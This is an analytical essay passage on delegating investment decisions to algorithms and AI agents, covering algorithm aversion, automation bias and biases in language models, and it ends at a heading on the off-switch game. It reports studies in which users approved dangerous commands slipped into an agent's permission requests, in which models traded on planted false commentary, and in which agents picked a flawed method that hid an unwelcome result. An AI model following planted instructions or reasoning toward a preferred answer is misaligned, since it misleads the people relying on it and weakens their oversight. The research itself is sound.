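Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, tested the role of control in trading. In the summer of 2020, 409 people, mostly students at the University of Pisa, traded three artificial stocks three times a day for three weeks. They traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, in random order, and then chose whether to use the algorithm in the third. Price trends tended to continue, so the best strategy was to sell losers and keep winners, the opposite of the disposition effect.

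One algorithm followed this strategy, while the other stopped people from trading. Each had a version that people could override and one that they couldn't. The table shows the disposition effect in the first week, for which the best strategy scores about −0.5. The last column shows how many of the people who had used the algorithm the week before adopted it.

| Trading with | Disposition effect | Adopted in week 3 |
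|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.09 | Not applicable |
| Best strategy, no override | −0.32 | 41% |
| Best strategy, override allowed | −0.13 | 50% |
| No trading, no override | −0.01 | 19% |
| No trading, override allowed | −0.02 | 32% |

Only 37% of all participants adopted an algorithm, although everyone would have gained on average from the one with the best strategy. Allowing overrides attracted more people but weakened the best algorithm, which reduced the disposition effect by 0.41 without overrides and by 0.22 with them. If adopters benefited as much as the average user, the version without overrides would reduce the effect more overall (41% adoption × 0.41 = 0.17) than the version with them (50% × 0.22 = 0.11). This comparison is rough, and among people who had used the algorithm two weeks before choosing, adoption was about 38% for both versions.

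Luck had a larger influence on the choice. Among the quarter of people with the worst results when trading alone, 46% adopted an algorithm, compared with 31% of the quarter with the best results. But results in this market mostly didn't reflect skill. The best strategy was right about 55% of the time and its exact opposite about 45%. Over a week of 63 decisions, luck alone typically moves the success rate by about 6 points in either direction, so people couldn't reliably judge from one week of trading whether they needed help.

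The people who needed the algorithm most were also somewhat less likely to adopt it. About 32% of those with the strongest disposition effect did, compared with 41% of those with the weakest. In the Swedish experiment, however, worse decision-makers were more likely to delegate to the algorithm. One possible reason is that the Swedish participants chose before seeing any results, so a lucky streak couldn't mislead them.

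Other studies cast doubt on a general aversion to algorithms. Holzmeister and colleagues cite work by Germann and Merkle that found no such aversion in investing. Participants chose whichever had earned more, a human fund manager or an algorithm, and they didn't punish the algorithm's errors more harshly. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) reports three experiments on financial and romantic decisions, in which 841 people weighed the loss of control against the promised benefit. The balance depended on the setting. Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared people's responses to investment recommendations from ChatGPT and from a financial professional, in three experiments with 1,176 people.

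When people avoid algorithms, the remedy depends on their reason. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, distinguishes a belief that algorithms are worse at the task from a dislike of using them. A good track record can correct a mistaken belief, but it may do little to persuade someone who prefers a human decision-maker.

### How pension funds hire and fire

Companies and public bodies that sponsor pension plans usually hire outside firms to invest the money. They have staff and consultants who might help them choose better, but they may also want someone to blame. Chang and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, who argued that corporate treasurers hire outside managers partly to reduce their own responsibility for poor results.

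Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors*, examined the decisions of about 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had beaten the market by a wide margin, but this advantage disappeared after the hiring. They fired managers for several reasons, including poor returns. Fired managers then typically performed about as well as the market, and sometimes better. Sponsors would have earned about the same if they had kept the managers they replaced.

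This looks like the same performance chasing that Freer and colleagues found, at a much larger scale. The best counterargument is that the sponsors were learning sensibly. In a model by Berk and Green (2004), investors move money to managers who seem skilled, and the extra money makes it harder for those managers to keep beating the market, so returns after hiring are ordinary. A fired manager, with less money to invest, may then do better. Ordinary returns after a change therefore don't prove that the change was a mistake.

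But this defense doesn't show that sponsors gained anything by switching, and switching costs money. How much a bad record should count depends on how noisy it is. Suppose that managers' true skill varies by about 1 percentage point a year, while luck moves any single year's result by about 5 points. If a manager trails the market by 5 points a year for n years, a sensible estimate of the manager's skill is

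−5 × n / (n + 25)

After one bad year, the estimate is about −0.2 points a year, and after three it is about −0.5. If replacing the manager costs 2% of the money, an average replacement would take about ten years to pay for itself after one bad year and nearly four after three. With these invented but plausible numbers, firing a manager can make sense after a long run of poor results but rarely after a single bad year.

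## Do people stop checking a system that seems to work?

Pension sponsors who fire a manager after one bad year react too strongly to poor results. When results are good, people can make the opposite error and keep using a system without checking what it does. Psychologists call this automation bias. In controlled studies, people accept wrong advice that many of them would have rejected on their own, and a test with a coding agent suggests that people check less with repetition.

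### Two kinds of error

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report* as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, and a commission error is following the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

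Suppose Ruth's $15,000 in stocks is all in one industry. Her robo-advisor has no access to that account, so it never warns her, and she makes an omission error by not checking it herself. If the robo-advisor suggests more risk because her file still lists a salary, and she accepts although she has just lost her job, she makes a commission error. Older research on aviation and monitoring tasks found both errors with automation that didn't use AI.

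One proposed reason people stop checking is limited attention. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, or relying on automated advice, from bias, or adopting it without independent checks, and traced both to how people divide their attention. Checking takes time from other work, so checking less can be sensible. If one in 500 of an agent's actions is wrong and a check catches half of the errors, checking an action is worth 10 cents when an error costs $100 and $50 when it costs $50,000. Skipping checks becomes a bias when a person checks actions with expensive potential errors as rarely as those with cheap ones.

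People also become less careful with a system that has done well. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

When responsibility is shared, a reviewer may also assume that the software has already caught any problem, while whoever set up the software assumes that the reviewer will catch it. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible, but that doesn't make her more likely to check.

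### When the advice is wrong

The clearest measurement comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
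|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. However, the researchers made up the suggestions, and a real product that was wrong in 30% of cases would not stay in use for long.

The effect was much milder in a trial with a working system. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 observations, and the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Only 12 met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is about one in ten wrong predictions and 0.2% of all observations. Total harm depends on how often the system errs as well as how often people follow it, so strong automation bias can do little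 damage when the system is good.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got suggestions without errors, and the other got suggestions with serious errors deliberately inserted. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, and those given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician.

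*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on a follow-up trial of a possible remedy. In the trial, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained a serious error in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a traffic light and numerical rating for each case, based on the average judgment of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

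The trial can't show which part of the nudge worked. The errors were also easy for the traffic light to flag, because the researchers had planted them and other models weren't particularly likely to make the same ones. When models make the same mistake for the same reason, the light may stay green.

### Effort, attitude and reasons

Beck and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on what makes people accept errors. They asked 2,784 people in the US to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten figures that supposedly came from an AI, though the researchers had written them all. The analysis covered the last seven, four of which were wrong.

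Half the participants had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a figure. The extra work made them less willing to reject figures, so they let more errors through. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse than the other half's (68% against 66%).

A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't clearly improve accuracy, although it may have been too small or too hard to win. People who saw three wrong figures at the start didn't clearly check the rest any better than people who saw three correct ones. This seems to conflict with the idea that people trust a system more after it has been right, but people who miss the early errors learn nothing from them, and three examples may be too few to change their trust.

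Attitudes toward AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a favorable view of AI missed more errors than skeptics did. Participants caught 82% of errors like swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Similarly, an investor checking an AI's work would probably notice an order for 1,000 shares instead of 100, but miss a portfolio built on the wrong idea of risk.

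The best recent financial experiment found that people followed AI advice only partway. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 Korean employees with workplace pensions divided an imaginary balance among eleven products. Each then saw one of two fixed, AI-generated recommendations and could revise the portfolio. Some 81% did. Of those, 95% moved toward the recommendation, and they made about half of the change it called for.

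People took more or less risk depending on which of the two recommendations they were randomly given. Their expected returns differed too, but there was no detectable difference in return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference either, which counts against the idea that people will judge advice on its reasons if they can read them. The money was imaginary and people got advice only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would still have relied half on their own judgment after a year of good results.

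### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

People may also skip checks because they believe they already know what the system will do. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested how accurate such beliefs are. In January 2025, 300 people in the US made nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, for small amounts of real money. They then predicted what the AI chatbot GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf in those problems and one new one. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its average answer.

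| Decision | People's average choice | What they expected from the AI | What the AI chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens bet out of 200, with a 50% chance of getting back 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
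| Chose to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, people expected the AI to choose much as people do. He et al. measure this with a number r, which is 0 if people expect the AI to copy the average person and 1 if they predict its choice exactly. For the bet out of 100 tokens, the average prediction was 4.5 tokens from the human average and 24.7 from the AI's choice, so r is 4.5 / (4.5 + 24.7), or 0.15. Across the problems, r ranged from 0.08 to 0.20.

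People also projected their own tastes onto the AI. Someone who bet 10 tokens more than average expected the AI to bet about 4 more. This share, which He and colleagues call ρ (rho), was between 0.35 and 0.50 in every problem except the prisoner's dilemma, where it was 0.15. Frequent users of AI tools projected about as much as infrequent users. In September 2025, another 300 people predicted other people's choices instead of the AI's. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

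Nobody in the experiment delegated anything. He and colleagues use a mathematical model to work out how such beliefs would affect delegation. In an investment version of the model, the right share of stocks for Ruth varies with market conditions, with a standard deviation of σ points around her usual share. She can keep her usual share, study the conditions at a cost c and get the share right, or delegate to an AI for free. Her loss is the square of the distance between her share and the right one, so if she keeps her usual share, her average loss is σ².

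The AI misses the right share by b points, but Ruth expects it to miss by only r × b. She therefore delegates when

r²b² < σ² and r²b² < c

although her true loss from delegating is b². He and colleagues use this to construct a case in which a better AI leaves its user worse off. Let σ be 4 points and r be 0.2, and suppose that studying the market costs Ruth more than it is worth to her.

| | Old AI | Improved AI |
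|---|---|---|
| Points by which the AI misses | 21 | 19 |
| Points by which Ruth expects it to miss | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Loss she expects from delegating | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| Loss from keeping her usual share | 16 | 16 |
| What she does | Keeps her usual share | Delegates |
| Her actual loss | 16 | 361 |

The improved AI is better on every problem, and someone with accurate beliefs would use neither version. Ruth is worse off because the improvement leads her to start delegating. With these numbers, delegation hurts her whenever the AI misses by between 4 and 20 points. The harm is greatest when the AI is just good enough for her to delegate, and it shrinks as the AI gets better. Once the AI misses by less than 4 points, she gains.

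In the model, projecting one's own tastes can also leave people with slightly unusual tastes worse off than people with more unusual ones. Suppose the AI chooses perfectly for the average investor and ρ is 0.4. If Ruth's ideal share is 6 points from the average investor's, she expects the AI to miss by only 3.6, so she delegates and loses 36. She would have lost only 16 by keeping her usual share. Someone whose ideal share is 7 points from the average expects a miss of 4.2, decides against delegating and loses 16.

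The model assumes that delegation is all or nothing and that the investor never sees the AI's choice or learns from it. Ruth, though, can see what share of her robo-advisor account is in stocks, and if she looked, she would notice that it was 19 points off. The model better fits an AI agent that makes many small choices, because it is harder to tell from a list of trades whether the agent shares her attitude to risk. The size of r may also have changed, since the experiment used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date and answered without working through the problem first. He and colleagues expect self-projection to last longer, because people with different tastes can't all be right about the same answer.

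### Approving without looking

Requiring approval for each action is supposed to keep people checking. The best data on whether it does come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

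Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they have stopped checking, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, so they do exercise judgment when a request looks important.

A stronger test used 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic built blocked 89% of the same commands.

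Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake would not have damaged anything they cared about. Testers who skim may also get through more requests, which would exaggerate the decline. Even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, people would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

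Experienced users of AI agents often stop approving each action, but they don't stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found, in data from late 2025 and early 2026, that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users.

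Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or a correction (32%). However, someone who has stopped approving actions can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if her attention stayed the same. People who reach 750 sessions also differ from those who quit after 20. The figures don't measure how many errors went uncaught, which matters most for automation bias.

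Nobody has published comparable figures for investors who use agents. By default, Robinhood's customers approve each trade, and an agent that trades several times a day would send its owner more than 50 requests within weeks. It is unknown whether the habit builds up over weeks as it does within a session. Investors may check trades more carefully because their own money is at stake, or less carefully because a bad trade looks much like a good one until later. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, warn that in high-volume settings human review can become a rubber stamp unless the reviewer has the time, information and incentive to disagree. They add that most research so far covers people's willingness to use AI or their self-reported use, not how far they actually rely on it.

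### Limits that only get wider

People can also reduce checking in advance by loosening the rules for when the system must stop. CFA Institute's *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog post for investment professionals, calls this "governance drift". A firm widens a limit to have fewer overrides and never tightens it again. It uses the system for new purposes because the system seems to work, and staff start to assume its output is correct.

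Trading limits tend to get looser because a limit that is too tight is a visible nuisance each time it stops a trade, while one that is too loose causes no trouble until there is a large loss. If a fund may hold no more than 5% of its money in one stock, and its managers raise that cap by a tenth of its current level each time it gets in the way, the cap will be nearly 12% after nine increases, even though none of them looked important.

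The post's evidence for this pattern is thin. Its main example is the hedge fund firm Two Sigma, which agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges. A researcher there had altered live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. That shows weak control over who could change the models, not managers knowingly widening limits a little at a time. The post also cites a 2025 review by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which found outdated policies, unclear accountability and insufficient testing at algorithmic trading firms. Neither source measures how often firms loosen their limits or tighten them again.

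Anthropic has data on how often programmers let an AI agent act without asking them first. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. Some of this is sensible, since an agent that asks about every harmless command is hardly worth using, but a broad rule also lets dangerous commands through.

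The CFA Institute post recommends that the committee that approves a fund's investment policy also approve any change to the system's limits. It also recommends that committees regularly review how often the system runs close to a limit and where people have overridden it. For someone like Ruth, who has no committee, a rough equivalent would be to have any change to a limit expire after a few months unless she renews it.

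### Neglect and panic in the same person

The same person could show both automation bias and panic, though they seem like opposite failings. In a calm year, Ruth might approve every trade and then stop opening the app. When the market falls, she reads a headline, checks her account for the first time in months and sees a large loss. She hasn't watched the system recover from smaller losses, and research on algorithm aversion found that people tend to turn against an algorithm after seeing it err. The notice that the EU requires after a 10% fall could have the same effect, because it reaches an inattentive client just when she is most likely to react badly.

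Neglect can also prevent panic, since someone who doesn't look has nothing to react to. The French savings-plan records are better evidence for this than the story about Ruth. Savers ignored more alerts in falling markets and showed no sign of panic selling, although they couldn't easily withdraw their money. The UK experiment can't settle the question because its figures for overrides after a bad week are group averages, which would look the same if some people were always inattentive and others always nervous.

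To settle the question, researchers would need to follow each client's logins, approvals, limit changes and withdrawals through a calm year and then a crash. If neglect leads to panic, the clients who approved trades fastest in the calm year should be more likely than others to withdraw in the crash. Brokerages that let clients use agents presumably have the records to check this.

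## Does the AI bring biases of its own?

A client who approves trades without looking depends on the system's judgment. A robo-advisor that follows a fixed formula makes few judgments beyond those its provider built in. An AI agent that runs on a language model forecasts prices, weighs evidence and picks investments, and researchers have found systematic errors in all three. These errors aren't moved bias, because clients don't make them, but clients still pay for them.

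### The human alternative

An AI adviser's biases should be compared with those of the human adviser a client might otherwise hire. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, studied Canadian advisers and their clients. The advisers typically invested their own money the way they told their clients to, which suggests that commissions, which critics usually blame for bad advice, weren't the only cause. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and diversified too little. Their net returns were about −3% a year, close to their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, so they weren't doing it to impress clients.

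A 2016 draft by Linnainmaa and colleagues uses records from 1999 to 2013 on about 566,000 clients and 4,733 advisers whose own accounts were in the data. Index and target-date funds made up 1.4% of the average client's portfolio and 1.1% of the average adviser's. When clients had to change advisers because theirs had died, retired or resigned, their trading changed too. A client who went from an adviser who bought out-of-favor funds to one who chased returns began to chase returns as well.

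Human advice of this kind is also expensive. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites Canadian evidence that advised portfolios cost about 2.5% a year, roughly 1.5 percentage points more than comparable lifecycle funds. An AI could have many biases and still be better than such advice.

### A stock market run by language models

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built an artificial stock market in which every trader was a language model. Each trader began with 100 units of cash and four shares, and the market ran for 20 periods after three practice rounds. Cash earned 5% a period. Each share paid 0.4 or 1.0 units a period with equal odds, 0.7 on average, and the researchers bought back every share for 14 at the end. Since 0.7 is 5% of 14, a share was worth 14 throughout, and the researchers told the models so.

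They used 14 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025 and now out of date. Some markets held 20 copies of one model, and others held 12 copies each of two models. In every period, each trader wrote down its plans, forecast the price up to ten periods ahead and placed orders. The table gives the typical distance (root mean squared error) between the market price and 14 in the single-model markets.

| Model | Typical distance from 14 |
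|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |

On average, prices climbed well above 14 in the early periods and then fell back, as they do when people trade in such experiments. But the models differed enormously, even within one family. Switching an agent from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 would have greatly changed how it traded, even with the same instructions.

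Across all the markets, the models' forecasts followed recent price changes. After a rise, the models forecast further gains, although a trader who knows a share is always worth 14 should expect a price above that to fall. In forecasts ten periods ahead, the latest period's return counted more than three times as much as the return two periods earlier. Some of these forecasts may have been accurate, because prices keep rising for a while in a market full of trend chasers.

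The models also showed a disposition effect. They were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be net sellers when their shares were worth more than they had paid, or 3.3 points after Ouyang and Sui accounted for the models' price forecasts. Two choices in the analysis weaken this evidence. The researchers counted each trader's first four shares as bought at 14, the share's fundamental value, so a trader who had bought no others had a gain exactly when the share was overpriced, which is when selling makes sense. They also pooled the models, even though a market whose price hardly ever leaves 14 has almost no gains to sell or trends to chase. The bias may therefore belong to only some of the models, not to all 14 models as the researchers suggest.

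The models differed most clearly from people in how closely their trades followed their forecasts. When a model forecast a higher return, it was significantly more likely to buy. Human investors act on their expectations only weakly, according to a 2021 study by Giglio and colleagues that Ouyang and Sui use for comparison. Ouyang and Sui can't say how many times stronger the link is in the models, because they measured whether a model bought, while the human study measured how people divided their portfolios. They attribute the stronger link to the fact that a model has no account to log in to and no reason to procrastinate, and still has its forecast in the text it works from when it places an order.

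People who delegate decisions to AI can lose the protection that inertia gives them against their own bad forecasts. For example, Ruth may feel sure that technology stocks will double but never get around to buying any, while an AI agent with the same mistaken forecast would place the order.

### What a prompt can correct

Ouyang and Sui also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged particular habits. Without them, the price averaged about 17. Telling every trader to pay less attention to price trends and more to the share's true value lowered the average to 15.4, while encouraging trend chasing raised it to 22.3. The most successful instruction, which discouraged forecasting from past prices, lowered it to 14.7. Instructions against the disposition effect made no clear difference.

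An agent's owner writes part of its instructions, which she can use to correct a bias or make it worse. The traders also already knew what a share was worth, which gave the corrections an advantage they would not have in a real market.

General advice to be rational helps less. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models, 100 times each. The models included a large one from 2023 or 2024, a smaller version and an older one from each of four families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama).

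Six questions were about preferences. In one, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second version of the question, she receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both versions, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. The other ten questions were about beliefs, such as whether a small sample is as informative as a large one.

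| Model | Preference questions answered mostly as people do (of 6) | Belief questions answered mostly rationally (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Claude 2, an older model, gave human-like answers to only one preference question. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them get the statistics right, but they didn't test this explanation.

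The preference result is more worrying for investors because Heimer and colleagues used the same pattern, playing safe when ahead and gambling when behind, to explain why traders cashed in gains and held on to losing investments. The large models also still made some belief errors. When shown a chart of a random series, they forecast the next value well, but when forecasting five steps ahead they expected recent movements to last too long, as people do.

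Bini and colleagues then tried to correct the answers. Asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk, raised rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. Adding a four-step recipe for the calculation didn't help. Adding a summary of known human errors, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29% on the three questions they tested.

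### Newer models and investment questions

*Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (Schmitt, 2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers at Auburn University and the University of Tulsa asked 48 models investment questions in neutral and slanted versions. To test framing, they described one bond as having a 90% chance of keeping its investment-grade rating and another as having a 10% chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment described positively. In a test of anchoring, or being swayed by an irrelevant number, the models had everything they needed to value a stock, but mentioning that it had traded at $50 a year earlier still shifted their valuations.

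Newer models were less prone to both errors but much more averse to losses. This fits Bini and colleagues' findings, since anchoring is a mistake about facts and loss aversion is a preference.

In October 2026, Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, on 30 management scenarios covering six biases. Only anchoring affected the models in the same direction as it affects people. Framing reliably moved their answers in the opposite direction, and loss aversion also appeared to be reversed, though that result was less certain. The test had only five scenarios for each bias and none about investing, so it can't overturn the Auburn result, but it does suggest that people's errors are a poor guide to a given model's errors.

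Models that reasoned at length before answering were no less biased than similar models that didn't, and longer reasoning did not reliably improve answers. Telling the model to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, a promising result that fell just short of statistical significance.

### Same data, different conclusions

An agent that researches an investment also decides which evidence to trust. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether agents' existing beliefs influence such decisions. The study tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on topics in medicine, elections and geopolitics, not finance.

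In the medical task, each agent received 20,000 invented patient records and had to judge whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The exposure was harmful, and the data were the same in every version except for its label, which was alcohol, "exposure X" or a COVID-19 vaccine. Yang had already found that all four agents considered alcohol the most likely cause and the vaccine the least likely.

Three of the agents consistently found harm when the label was alcohol but not when it was the vaccine, partly because of the method they chose. Adjusting for medical visits and medication after the exposure hides some of the harm. This table gives the share of runs in which each agent settled on that flawed method.

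| Agent | Labeled alcohol | Labeled vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent. The label did not change its yes-or-no conclusions in medicine and geopolitics and had only a limited effect in the election task. Yang found that the model often applied the same analytical rule whether or not the results supported its earlier belief, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

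Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. A doctor should need stronger evidence to believe that a vaccine causes throat cancer than that alcohol does. But in a second version of the data, where the exposure was harmless and the flawed method made it look harmful, GLM-5.2 and Gemini chose that method only for alcohol. Agents that thought the two exposures called for different methods would have made the same choices in both versions. When Yang spelled out what to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure, the gap between GLM-5.2's conclusions about alcohol and the vaccine narrowed from 88 points to 54 but didn't close.

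Language models have similar biases about investments. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) cites research that found preferences for certain sectors, company sizes and past price movements. These preferences differed between models and sometimes persisted despite contrary evidence. The training text is one likely source. CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) points out that models learn from financial coverage dominated by heavily discussed stocks. So if Ruth asked an agent to compare a famous company with an obscure one that had identical accounts, the answer might be biased. She could remove the names and ask again.

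### What the provider earns

Providers can also bias a system deliberately, or at least in ways that make them money. Most robo-advisors charge a percentage of the client's assets, which removes the adviser's incentive to sell whatever pays the highest commission, but Feng and colleagues describe the conflicts of interest that remain. A provider may favor its own funds, which earn it a second fee, or take a share of revenue from other firms whose products it recommends. Its sign-up process may steer clients toward premium services.

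A default allocation to cash could also favor the provider if its own bank holds the money. Suppose a provider keeps 10% of Ruth's $85,000 in cash, and its bank earns 2 percentage points more on that money than it pays her. The bank makes $170 a year, the same as a 0.2% advisory fee on her whole portfolio. If the cash would have earned 4 points more invested with the rest of her portfolio, she gives up $340 a year. She is unlikely to notice, because holding some cash looks like ordinary caution, and under default execution the money stays there until she objects.

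A provider's own products aren't always worse for the client. Rossi and Utkus found that Vanguard's service moved people into cheaper funds, which Vanguard itself runs. With AI agents, the conflict of interest may shift from what the client holds to how often she trades. Feng and colleagues note that Robinhood relies on payment for order flow, in which trading firms pay it for sending them customers' orders. A brokerage paid this way earns more when agents trade more, even if the customer chose the language model and wrote the instructions herself.

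### Many users, few models

When one investor panics and another forgets to rebalance, their mistakes partly cancel out in the market. Mistakes by a thousand agents that run on similar models may not. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similar models' trades are. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that the gap between price and true value explained. If the remainder has variance σ² for each model and an average correlation of c between models, the average over N models has a variance of

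(1 − c)σ²/N + cσ²

Adding models shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so averaging eight models would cut the variance to about 0.011. Eight independent models would have cut it to 0.003.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and sharing a provider made no clear difference. The evidence is limited because it covers only seven models, but other research supports it. Ross and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that models agreed on about 60% of wrong answers.

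Acting alike isn't always harmful. In a simulated market, the price stayed closer to its true value when language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the stated fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When language models made all the trades, the price strayed from its true value five to seven times as far as it did with random traders alone. The commentary also told the models to trade on the lower figure, so this was partly a test of whether they would follow planted instructions.

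Shared errors also make it less useful for an investor to ask several models. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that language models' shared errors in live trading calls leaned toward optimism. If three models are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right about 77% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, in a standard model of correlated votes, it is right only 65% of the time, so the second and third opinions add little. The user's wording can also push the models in the same direction. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT and one of Ross's co-authors, told Axios (2025), in *ChatGPT loves this bull market. Human investors are more cautious*, that AI's optimism makes it prone to agree with whoever is asking.

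Ang and colleagues see the same danger in their own system of portfolio agents. They warn that if all 21 run on one language model, apparent diversification could become "a single hidden bet". Using different mathematical methods to build the portfolios helps, but the errors can return when the agents judge one another's work. Ang and colleagues recommend mixing models from several developers and adding optimizers that don't use a language model at all. Results from Ross and colleagues suggest that adding these optimizers would help more than mixing models.

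For now, shared errors are probably a bigger problem for the people who rely on agents than for the market. By late September 2026, only about one in 200 Robinhood customers had opened an account for an agent. Robo-advisors can even steady prices, because thousands of accounts that rebalance by the same rule all buy stocks after a fall.

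## When should a person keep the power to override or stop the system?

AI systems make mistakes, so clients have a reason to keep some power to override or stop them. But people also misuse that power. In the UK experiment, overrides caused all of the loss that remained under default execution. Whether the power is worth keeping depends on how often the system is wrong, how often the person misjudges it, and whether both tend to fail at the same time.

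### The off-switch game

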